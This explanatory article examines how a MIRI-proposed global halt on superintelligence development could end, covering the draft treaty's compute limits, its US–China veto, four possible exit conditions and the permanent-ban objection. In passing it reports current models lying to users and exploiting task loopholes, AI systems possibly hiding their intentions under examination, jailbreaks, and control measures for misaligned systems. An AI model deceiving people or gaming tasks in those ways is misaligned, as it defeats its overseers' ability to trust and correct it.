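# Exit conditions for ending a global superintelligence halt

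## What is a global superintelligence halt, and in what ways could one end?

A global superintelligence halt is an enforced, worldwide stop to AI development that advances toward superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, wants governments to agree on such a halt, and in November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published an example of a treaty that could bring one about. The team presents the halt as temporary, with development toward superintelligence resuming once people know how to do it safely. Critics reply that MIRI has set no firm criteria for resuming development, so the halt could become a permanent ban. Part of this dispute is about what "end" means, because a halt could end in several ways, and only some of them relate to safety.

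MIRI's case for a halt rests on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve it in time. An automated training process shapes a modern AI system's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numerical settings or more. No one can inspect those settings to find out what the system would do in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to install a chosen goal. Despite their developers' best efforts, current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in the tasks they receive. People can survive and correct such failures in a weak system, but a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity before anyone corrected it. MIRI therefore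 holds that developers must solve alignment before they build such a system. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify stopping.

Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and so they also disagree about how a halt should end. Someone who expects alignment to be solved within five years will want a different treaty from someone who expects it to take fifty.

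### The off switch and the halt

MIRI distinguishes the halt from an "off switch", which the *Summary* of its 2025 paper on AI governance describes as the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development. That means knowing where the advanced chips are, having inspectors who can check how people use them, and having laws that let governments act on what the inspectors find. A halt is one use of that capacity. Governments could build the off switch without agreeing that they will ever need to use it. Because building it could take years, MIRI sees a strong case for starting before they agree.

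According to the same summary, a halt might begin with a serious AI accident that persuades governments to impose a short pause, which would give them time to set up a stable long-term moratorium. MIRI adds that governments might prefer not to wait for the accident, because a catastrophe may come without warning.

The distinction also matters when a halt ends. Governments could lift a halt without dismantling the off switch. They could allow large training runs again but keep the chip registers and inspectors, so that they could halt training again if something went wrong. This would be much less risky than dissolving the whole treaty, but people arguing about "ending the halt" can easily confuse the two.

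### What the draft agreement would restrict

The draft agreement works mainly through training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Compute is a rough stand-in for capability, but it has the advantage that inspectors can check it: training at the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. As MIRI's *Summary* of the draft sets them out, the main restrictions are these:

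- No one may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and take place under monitoring. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP.
- Owners must move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.
- Member states must restrict research that pushes general AI capabilities toward superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis remain legal.

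These limits are low by the standards of existing models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, or four to five times the ceiling. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but no one could train a new one at that scale.

The halt would therefore take hold well short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues intend this, because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities and they want to stop before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. This leaves room to end the halt in partial steps. A governing body could raise the training ceiling tenfold, watch what happened, and still be some way from permitting anyone to attempt superintelligence, though nobody knows how far.

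The research restrictions are the most contentious part of the draft. They exist because a limit on compute alone would gradually lose its effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. If that continued for five years, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that used about 240 times as much compute with the starting year's methods.

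Two institutions run the system. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, governs by consensus, so each has a veto. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) tracks chips, tests models and updates the thresholds, though the Council can overrule it. Other countries can join the agreement, and the Council can expand, though MIRI acknowledges that it might never do so. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action against a state or group that tries to build superintelligence anyway.

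### Four endings

An exit condition is a state of affairs that, once established, permits the restrictions of a halt to be relaxed or ended. Somebody has to establish that the condition holds, in a way that rivals will accept. Because the condition only permits a relaxation, somebody then has to decide whether to go ahead.

An authorised exit happens when the governing body decides to end the halt. This is the ending MIRI hopes for. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest some possible conditions for ending it, including an alignment field with a years-long record of success. The first difficulty is telling whether alignment science has become good enough for systems that nobody has yet built. The second is political, because the United States and China each have a veto and would have to reach the same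 answer at the same time.

A halt could instead expire on a set date. The parties would choose the date at the outset, before they knew how the research would go, so it might not match the progress actually made. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race, but they think it might not be long enough. An advantage of a set date is that those who want to extend the halt must persuade everyone else, whereas under an open-ended halt that burden falls on those who want to resume development.

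A halt could also end because a member withdrew, which requires no view about safety. Under the draft agreement, a member could leave on 12 months' notice, perhaps because a new government had come to power or a trade dispute had worsened. The halt would probably survive the loss of a country with no AI industry, but probably not the loss of the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The main questions about withdrawal are therefore what incentives keep the United States and China in the agreement, and what one could do during the notice period if the other decided to leave.

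Finally, a halt could collapse. A member might run a secret project, or a country outside the agreement might build what members have promised not to build. The treaty could formally remain in force, so recognising a collapse would depend partly on detecting such projects. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders of compliant countries may have to weigh the risk of a covert project reaching superintelligence against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building it themselves. If the Executive Council voted to end the halt for that reason, the exit would be formally authorised, but no one would have shown that building superintelligence had become safe.

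The criticism that MIRI's halt would be permanent concerns only the authorised exit. A halt with no workable authorised exit could still end by withdrawal or collapse, even if nobody had solved alignment. Supporters of the halt therefore also have reason to care about this criticism, because some members may look for another way out if they see no legitimate one.

### Pauses, moratoria and bans

People use "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" loosely in this debate, and the differences lie mostly in how each one ends.

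A pause of fixed length ends when the time is up, whatever anyone has learned in the meantime. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a small one in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He added that the delay could grow over time. This is one company's rule for itself and far from a global halt, but it has the same form, because the company may proceed once the 14 days have passed.

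A conditional moratorium lasts until a specified condition is met. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* describes one in Senator Sanders's September 2026 bill, which would require companies developing advanced AI to suspend that work until regulators had established appropriate safety requirements.

The same bill is also an example of a permanent ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Congress can repeal any statute, so a ban is permanent only in the sense that it sets no date or condition for its own end. Opponents would need a new political victory to lift it, and nothing in the text would require or invite legislators to reconsider.

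MIRI's proposal is designed as a conditional moratorium, but its condition differs in kind from the one in the Sanders bill. Regulators could end the American suspension by writing rules, which is within their power and might take a year or two. MIRI's proposal requires a mature science of alignment. A council can fund the research and judge the results, but it cannot create that science by drafting a document, and the results may come slowly or never. A conditional moratorium can therefore be nearly as brief as a fixed pause or nearly as lasting as a ban, depending on how hard it is to meet the condition and to tell when it has been met.

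### Where governments stood in late 2026

No global halt was in force at the end of November 2026, and no government had proposed MIRI's draft, or anything close to it, to other governments. However, the United States and China had begun to talk about AI risk.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue is not necessarily about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Its announced aims are modest. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment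 in control, and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

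MIRI has sketched a staged path from the present to its treaty, and the Shenzhen talks belong near the start of it. In the first stage, the two powers make a joint commitment on the misuse of AI and begin tracking their own chips. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Only then do they negotiate limits they can verify. The incident channel resembles a second-stage measure, and the dialogue's announced aims do not include a limit on training.

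The United States and China would have to run MIRI's Executive Council by consensus, but the American position is also openly hostile to what a halt would require. While in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

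Britain has gone further in its language. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control. He cited a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That is close to MIRI's premise, but Burnham drew a milder conclusion. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His principles for the compact cover human control, transparency and independent verification of AI development, and spreading its benefits.

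## What does MIRI say must be true before a halt ends, and who would decide?

Between 2024 and 2026, MIRI became more specific about when a halt could end, but it never set a fixed test. Its fullest statement is a list of four possible conditions, which appears in the discussion section of the report containing the draft agreement, not in the agreement itself. Under the agreement, the United States and China would decide, and neither would have to apply the four conditions.

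### How MIRI's wording has changed

In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time. It said in its newsletter that it had grown somewhat more hopeful about governments agreeing to restrain frontier AI. MIRI said the restraint would have to last "a very long time", until the world had a realistic way to proceed, but did not explain how anyone would recognise one.

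In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that governments could lift the halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Presumably "justified" means that officials and companies would need evidence good enough to support their confidence. The agenda does not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Barnett and Scher expect the work to take years or decades, partly because the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems. They want the halt to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

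Barnett and Scher also divide the halt into two phases. A short-term pause would deal with the immediate danger, and it could begin in the United States, where most frontier development takes place. A long-term, globally enforced moratorium would follow. They think governments can mostly postpone the question of what to do during the moratorium, because by then many more people would be working on it. They do suggest that members could use narrow AI in biology and medicine from the start, and that other restrictions would ease gradually as people came to understand AI systems better. Humanity might also set up an international project to develop advanced AI slowly, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The agenda's roughly 400 research questions include the conditions under which such a project could get an exception. In a table comparing strategies, Barnett and Scher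 list "Not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

In his August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented a draft of the treaty. He argued that people might need a lot of time to learn how to develop AI safely, and that a race with China would leave them only a couple of months. He discussed how to stop development and how to verify that others had stopped, but proposed no rule for starting again.

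The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, implies something like an exit condition. In the passage that Scher and colleagues quote, the book's prediction of human extinction applies to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI, so very different techniques and a much better understanding could change the prediction. The passage does not specify how different the techniques or how much better the understanding would have to be.

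MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a full example treaty in the book's online supplement, deliberately omits an exit plan. MIRI explains in a closing note that a more ambitious treaty could commit its members to a shared vision of how AI development might eventually continue. MIRI left this out because agreeing on one seemed an extra difficult step. Governments can agree to stop the race without agreeing on what comes afterwards, and they could negotiate that separately. On the page introducing the draft, MIRI calls it "a starting point, not an ending point" and warns that its staff are not policy experts.

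This is a reasonable way to get a treaty signed, since each extra subject gives negotiators more to disagree about. But it postpones the argument about exit conditions until after the halt has begun, when some members may have come to prefer the halt to any likely alternative.

The November 2025 report then added the four conditions, and a 2026 conference version kept the same list. In the conference version, Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to carry out a public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. MIRI's four conditions include scientific consensus but not public support.

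### The four possible conditions

Scher and colleagues write that the conditions for lifting restrictions "may include" these four, and that the exact details remain open to debate. They do not specify whether all four are necessary or whether meeting them all would be enough.

One condition is a strong alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems. Some of this could be measured if researchers published a list of problems in advance and outsiders checked which ones they solved and whether the solutions lasted. Obvious candidates are lying to users and exploiting loopholes, which MIRI finds in current models, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent. For example, a council could require that no outside team had jailbroken the best available models for five years. MIRI leaves open how many years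 the record must cover, which problems count and who would choose them.

MIRI's own argument raises a further difficulty. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, where humanity could not recover from a failure. During a halt, researchers would have only existing models and new ones trained below the ceiling, so they would build their record mostly on the easier problems. It is harder to say how much they could learn from that record about a superintelligence.

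Another condition is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Pollsters already measure expert opinion on AI. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. A council could ask a similar question every year, but it would have to decide whom to ask and how much agreement to require. It would also need to consider dissent carefully, because if 95 per cent of specialists were satisfied, the other 5 per cent might include the people who had found a flaw. Governments that wanted a particular answer could put pressure on their own scientists.

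Strong controls on misuse and proliferation are probably the easiest condition to measure, because much of the work consists of counting chips. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues give a timetable for bringing existing chips under monitoring. Inspectors would start on the first day with clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s, then reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10, clusters above 100 by day 100, and everything above the 16-chip limit within two years. A council could check their progress against those dates, but it would be less sure how many chips there were in total. The report estimates that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. With a range that wide, inspectors could account for every chip they knew about without knowing what share they had missed. A chip count also would not show whether people could misuse the AI systems that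 members were still allowed to run.

The remaining condition is the creation of a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. Anyone could verify that the project existed and had inspectors on site, but "due caution" is a matter of judgment, and MIRI has not defined it. The project is also an odd precondition because it would do work that the halt forbids everyone else to do. The council would have to relax the rules for it before anyone could see whether it was proceeding carefully. It makes more sense as a description of how development would restart, in one supervised place. Barnett and Scher had asked what safety and security precautions such a project would need and what multilateral controls would make it properly democratic. The November report does not answer either question.

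Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may also want to solve or mitigate unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical destabilisation and misuse before ending the halt. Governments publish unemployment figures, but they would have to predict the effect of systems that did not yet exist. Power concentration and geopolitical stability have no agreed measure. It also matters a great deal whether leaders require a solution or only mitigation, because retraining and income support would mitigate unemployment, but no country has ever solved it. If leaders required solutions, these additions could keep the halt in place long after alignment researchers had finished their work, and a government that benefited from the halt would have several respectable reasons to refuse to end it.

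### Why MIRI wants governments to prepare for decades

Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt in case one is needed, mainly because nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment. They think alignment is probably hard, and they point out that it is difficult to be confident in a proposed solution. Leaders could shorten the halt if they later decided that less time was enough, but a government that had planned for only five years might have to negotiate an extension just as the restrictions ran out.

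This reasoning assumes that leaders could shorten the halt. Under the draft agreement, shortening it would require the consent of both the United States and China, so if leaders prepared for a halt lasting decades, it might last that long even if the research took ten years.

As a second reason, Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want at least some years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if researchers solve alignment quickly.

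One objection is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had this aim, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team has pursued it too. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if developers had a detailed version of it and were much more cautious than they are now, but they doubt it for two reasons. The first AI systems with human-level ability might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and making them more capable would add to the danger. Those early systems might also be misaligned, in which case people would need some way to get useful work out of them anyway. It would be hard to justify confidence that either problem could be overcome.

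These are reasons not to rely on automation, but they do not show that it would fail. Barnett and Scher say future AI systems could help during a moratorium if people had strong reasons to trust them. But the draft agreement would stop development before such systems existed, so MIRI would deliberately give up the most capable research assistants and accept a longer halt as a result.

The report also contains a staged plan, which Scher and colleagues offer as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The agreement takes effect in stage four. In stage five, "Solving for ASI", the world directs its resources to the problems it must solve before superintelligence can be developed safely. These problems resemble those in the earlier lists: alignment, social and economic disruption, geopolitical instability, misuse and concentrated power. MIRI expects the list to change as people learn more.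 Governments would also protect critical infrastructure together, build a system for responding quickly to new risks, and adapt the agreement to political or technical changes.

Stage six, "Safe implementation of superintelligence", is a single bullet point: the world puts the solutions into practice and keeps its safety and coordination mechanisms. Keeping those mechanisms is consistent with lifting the halt while retaining the off switch. The plan has no step between stages five and six at which a named body judges whether the solutions are good enough.

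### What the treaty text provides

None of the four conditions appears in the preamble or in the articles on governance, revision and duration. The preamble hints once that the halt is temporary, when members affirm the need to prevent the creation of superintelligence "under present conditions". Article I has no such qualification and bars members from developing superintelligence "by any means".

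In Article II of the treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would have that ability too, even if it would never use it, so building one would violate Article I even after alignment science had matured. To end the halt, the Executive Council would have to amend the treaty, because raising the limit on training compute would not be enough.

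The CTB would supply much of the evidence for any change. Under Article XIII it may test models that members have trained within the legal limits, at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. The tests would help it decide whether to revise the compute thresholds, the chip rules or the boundaries of restricted research. The CTB could summarise the results for member states, and its Director-General could release details to the public if that might reduce the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent START I, a nuclear arms treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared data from missile tests.

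The CTB would use these tests to find out how capable a model becomes with a given amount of compute, whether new prompting methods have made old models more powerful, and whether anyone is training a model for something dangerous, such as automating AI research. The tests could show that the limits had become too loose, but they are much less suited to showing that the world was ready for superintelligence, because the new models they cover would all be small by current standards.

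If the CTB wanted to relax a limit, for example by raising the training ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, the Director-General would propose the change under Article III. The United States or China could veto it, and no other country would have a vote unless the Council had expanded. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the thresholds.

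The same veto can also block tighter limits. The Director-General may immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research when delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Because training methods keep improving, a fixed ceiling becomes more permissive over time. A Council member could therefore loosen the halt by refusing to approve reductions.

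It is less clear how members would loosen the research restrictions in Article VIII. The emergency power covers them, but Article VIII is missing from the list of articles for which the CTB can propose ordinary technical changes. The commentary on Article XIII assumes that the CTB can propose such changes to Article VIII, so the omission may be a drafting slip. Negotiators would need to fix it, because researchers might need some relief before anyone was ready to raise the compute ceiling.

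Changing the treaty's purposes or governance requires an amendment under Article XIV. The Executive Council sends the proposed text to all members with an explanation of the reasons and expected effects. Other members can submit recommendations, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The amendment takes effect once the Council reaches consensus, and the other members do not have to ratify it. The United States and China could therefore end the global halt by agreeing between themselves, whether or not the four conditions had been met. Either country could also keep the halt in force even if everyone else believed that all four had been met.

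The Council must also hold a review conference every three years after the agreement takes effect and invite all members. They would assess whether the agreement was achieving its purposes, which is different from whether it was still needed. A delegation could argue that the "present conditions" in the preamble no longer held, but Article XIV gives the conference no power to act on that argument.

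The precedents here are mainly about strengthening treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members have never amended it but have adapted it at review conferences every five years. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have likewise used their five-yearly conferences to add non-binding confidence-building measures. MIRI chose a three-year interval because AI changes faster, and it thinks even that might be too long. The Outer Space Treaty suggests another way to adapt, since governments negotiated new treaties for new issues instead of amending it.

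| Step | Who starts it | What it requires | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a compute or chip limit | The CTB's Director-General | No veto from a Council member | The United States or China |
| Tighten a limit in an emergency | The Director-General | Nothing for 30 days, then Council approval | The United States or China, after 30 days |
| Amend the treaty to permit superintelligence | The Executive Council | Consensus in the Council | The United States or China |
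| Review the agreement | The Executive Council, every three years | An invitation to all members | It is mandatory, but has no power to change the rules |
| Withdraw | Any member | 12 months' notice and the surrender of chips | Nobody, but the state remains subject to enforcement |

Adding members to the Council would make the authorised exit harder, because each new member would get a veto. Other countries might see a Council of five as more legitimate than a Council of two, but any one of the five could keep the halt going.

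Under Article XV the agreement has unlimited duration, so the halt continues unless somebody acts to end it. This is common in treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, but note that such treaties do not always last. Governments replaced the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with a 1994 agreement that kept its rules and created the World Trade Organization. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 for an unlimited period. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's terms.

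A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. MIRI takes that wording from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice, but its 12-month period matches the Outer Space Treaty. During those 12 months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every chip cluster above the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. After the state leaves, other members could still use sanctions or force if it tried to build superintelligence.

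A state could therefore leave the treaty lawfully and still not be free to resume development. In practice, these terms would be hard to enforce against a major power. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips during its last year as a member. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem. North Korea withdrew from the NPT and went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme. The researchers mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. For instance, the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or manufacture chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence.

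A departing state must move its chips to a place that the Executive Council approves, and the Council decides by consensus. Articles III and XV don't specify whether a Council member that has given notice keeps its vote. If it does, a departing United States could reject every proposed destination for its chips.

### How the earlier draft differed

The book's online draft treaty almost reversed this balance of power. In it, MIRI proposed an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and all the treaty's members would elect the other ten for two-year terms. If the Council couldn't reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, it would decide by majority vote. If every member voted, eight could raise the training ceiling over the objections of both the United States and China. If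 only the minimum of ten attended, six would be enough.

Amending that treaty would have been much harder. Any member could propose an amendment, but a third of the membership had to support considering it, and a single refusal could defeat it. Even if the Council recommended the amendment, any country could block it by objecting within 90 days. A majority of the Council could therefore have relaxed the halt considerably through technical changes, but one small state could have prevented its formal end. By November MIRI had given control of both routes to the United States and China. This makes an authorised exit more practical, since two governments can agree more easily than 100 or more, but it leaves most of the people affected without a formal say.

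The earlier version had one small provision directly relevant to ending the halt, which let member states make voluntary contributions through the agency for research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Article III of the November draft has no equivalent. In both drafts, the technical body has divisions for tracking chips, checking how people use them, controlling research and reviewing models. Neither draft includes a division for alignment research, although the Director-General could create one.

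## Does the lack of fixed criteria make the halt a permanent ban?

The lack of fixed criteria would not by itself make the halt permanent. Under the draft agreement, the Executive Council may end the halt whenever its members agree, but nothing obliges them to. The objection that the halt amounts to a permanent ban therefore rests partly on the treaty text and partly on predictions about how governments would behave.

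### What MIRI wants in the end

MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". He spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible, until he recognised that alignment would not come free. He calls "now or never" a false dichotomy, because people could also take the time to do the job properly. MIRI's 2024 briefing on extinction risk similarly concluded that a safe way forward probably requires a long delay, which is different from giving up on superintelligence. Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher and critic of long pauses, notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence after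 some very long delay.

These statements make clear what MIRI intends but not what would happen, because the American and Chinese governments would run the halt. They might not want to build superintelligence, or might stop wanting to after 20 years of telling their citizens how dangerous it was.

### The objection, step by step

Critics rarely set out the objection in full, but it needs something like these steps:

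1. The halt continues until the Executive Council acts to end it.
2. The Council will act only once it is satisfied that developers can build superintelligence safely.
3. The Council will never be satisfied of that.
4. Members will not end the halt in any other way, such as by withdrawing or secretly breaking the rules.
5. The halt will therefore last for ever.

Under the treaty text, the halt lasts only until the Council acts, and the Council doesn't have to wait for evidence of safety. The United States and China could amend the treaty because they wanted faster economic growth, or because new leaders in both countries thought the danger was exaggerated. It's also doubtful that every member would stay and obey, since any of them may leave on 12 months' notice.

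Most of the dispute is about whether the Council could ever be satisfied. A critic might think that MIRI's criteria are too vague for anyone to meet, that the standard is too high, or that a government with a veto would refuse to admit that anyone had met it. People often treat these as one complaint, although they call for different remedies. A clearer test would reduce the vagueness, for example, but it would not stop a government that was determined to use its veto.

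### Are the criteria too vague to meet?

MIRI's four possible conditions are so vague that a research team hoping to end the halt would not know what to produce. This makes the end of the halt hard to predict, but the halt could end too early as easily as too late. If no rule specifies when alignment research has matured, the Council could declare it mature next year.

The argument that vague criteria make the halt permanent depends on officials treating doubt as a reason to keep it. They plausibly would, because an official who wrongly lifts the halt could be responsible for the deaths of everyone on Earth, whereas if the halt is wrongly kept, nobody can name the patients a superintelligence would have cured.

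Bostrom describes how delay could continue without anyone choosing a permanent ban. A council could postpone the launch each time the date came round, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps balking at the cold water. This could happen even if people's preferences never changed. Waiting a few more decades suits leaders who are neither very old nor very ill, and by then another healthy group may have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this where several developers could launch. He is more concerned about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The Executive Council could fairly be described as such a body.

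Supporters of the halt reply that the Council could judge safety cases once researchers produce credible ones. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Nobody knows what a convincing safety case for superintelligence would look like, so a technical threshold chosen today would seem more precise than it is. Supporters therefore think it makes sense to leave the decision to people who will know more.

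This is a good reason not to fix technical thresholds now, but it doesn't apply to procedure. Negotiators already know enough to decide who may submit a safety case, how soon the Council must answer, and whether it must explain a refusal. The draft's rules on governance and amendment leave all three questions open.

### Is the standard too high?

Under a stricter reading of MIRI's position, developers would have to prove a superintelligence safe before anyone could build it. Critics doubt that anyone could do this within decades, or perhaps centuries, because the main worry is that an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Years of good behaviour would not rule that out. Without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside AI models, a demand for proof would amount to a ban.

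Neither the draft agreement nor MIRI's four conditions requires proof, but MIRI's pessimism partly supports the critics. In the 2024 briefing, MIRI doubted that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment could correctly identify solutions that would not kill everyone. If well-funded experts can't recognise a working solution, a Council that relies on their advice can't either. More time would help only if the experts became better at judging solutions, which is one reason MIRI is interested in human intelligence augmentation.

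A strict standard can stop an activity without formally forbidding it. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on a debate about pausing AI, gives the example of American nuclear power. Building new reactors has remained legal, but American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. The essay exaggerates when it says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975, avoided major accidents by preventing the construction of any nuclear plant until 2023. Utilities opened many reactors in that period, though they had ordered or begun most of them earlier.

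Ending the halt might also look more dangerous the longer it lasted. If chips and training methods improved in the meantime, the first developers to resume training could make a sudden leap in capability. A council that foresaw this would hesitate to lift the halt, and the delay would make the leap larger. The draft agreement reduces this problem by restricting research as well as training, so the size of the leap would depend on how well those restrictions worked.

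### Would the halt slow the research needed to end it?

After MIRI published the draft in November 2025, some critics made the more practical objection that the halt would hold back the safety work that could justify ending it. They prefer to let development continue slowly under tight controls. They accept that the world might need to halt for decades, but they think MIRI blurs the difference between "might need" and "need". If alignment can be solved sooner, the speed of research in the meantime matters a great deal.

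Besides time, those researchers need computing power, money, talented colleagues and capable AI systems to use as assistants and as subjects for experiments. The halt would give them plenty of time but restrict their computing power and prevent them from training more capable systems. The critics want them to study the most capable models that people can safely contain instead. They think a safety case could rest on "control", which means monitoring and restricting a system so that it can't do serious harm even if it is misaligned.

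Supporters of the halt answer that the Council could make exceptions. A government team that needed a large amount of computing power for particular safety experiments could apply to the Council. An independent panel could check that nothing smaller would be enough, and the Council could then commission a data centre for them. Supporters also expect negotiations to take years. They argue that by then companies would already have built models about as capable as anyone could safely study, so researchers would lose little by stopping there. Researchers could also keep experimenting with existing models, since the draft lets people continue using them.

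The critics respond that a Council which approved such projects would be running the controlled development they had wanted all along. That narrows the disagreement to what happens when the Council can't agree. Under the draft, training a model above the ceiling would require a rule change, which either the United States or China could block. Supporters are right that the Council could approve the experiments, but they are relying on two rival governments to repeatedly approve projects that would make AI more capable.

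Some of the same critics have run war games of a similar halt and report that the halt often broke down. If those games are a good guide, a permanent ban is not the most likely result. The worry about the missing exit plan would then be that the world might waste the time gained and resume the race with its safety problems unsolved.

### Would a country with a veto ever agree?

Either the United States or China could keep the formal ban in place whatever the evidence showed. This is the strongest support in the text for the objection that the halt is a permanent ban, but it doesn't prove that one of them would always want to keep it.

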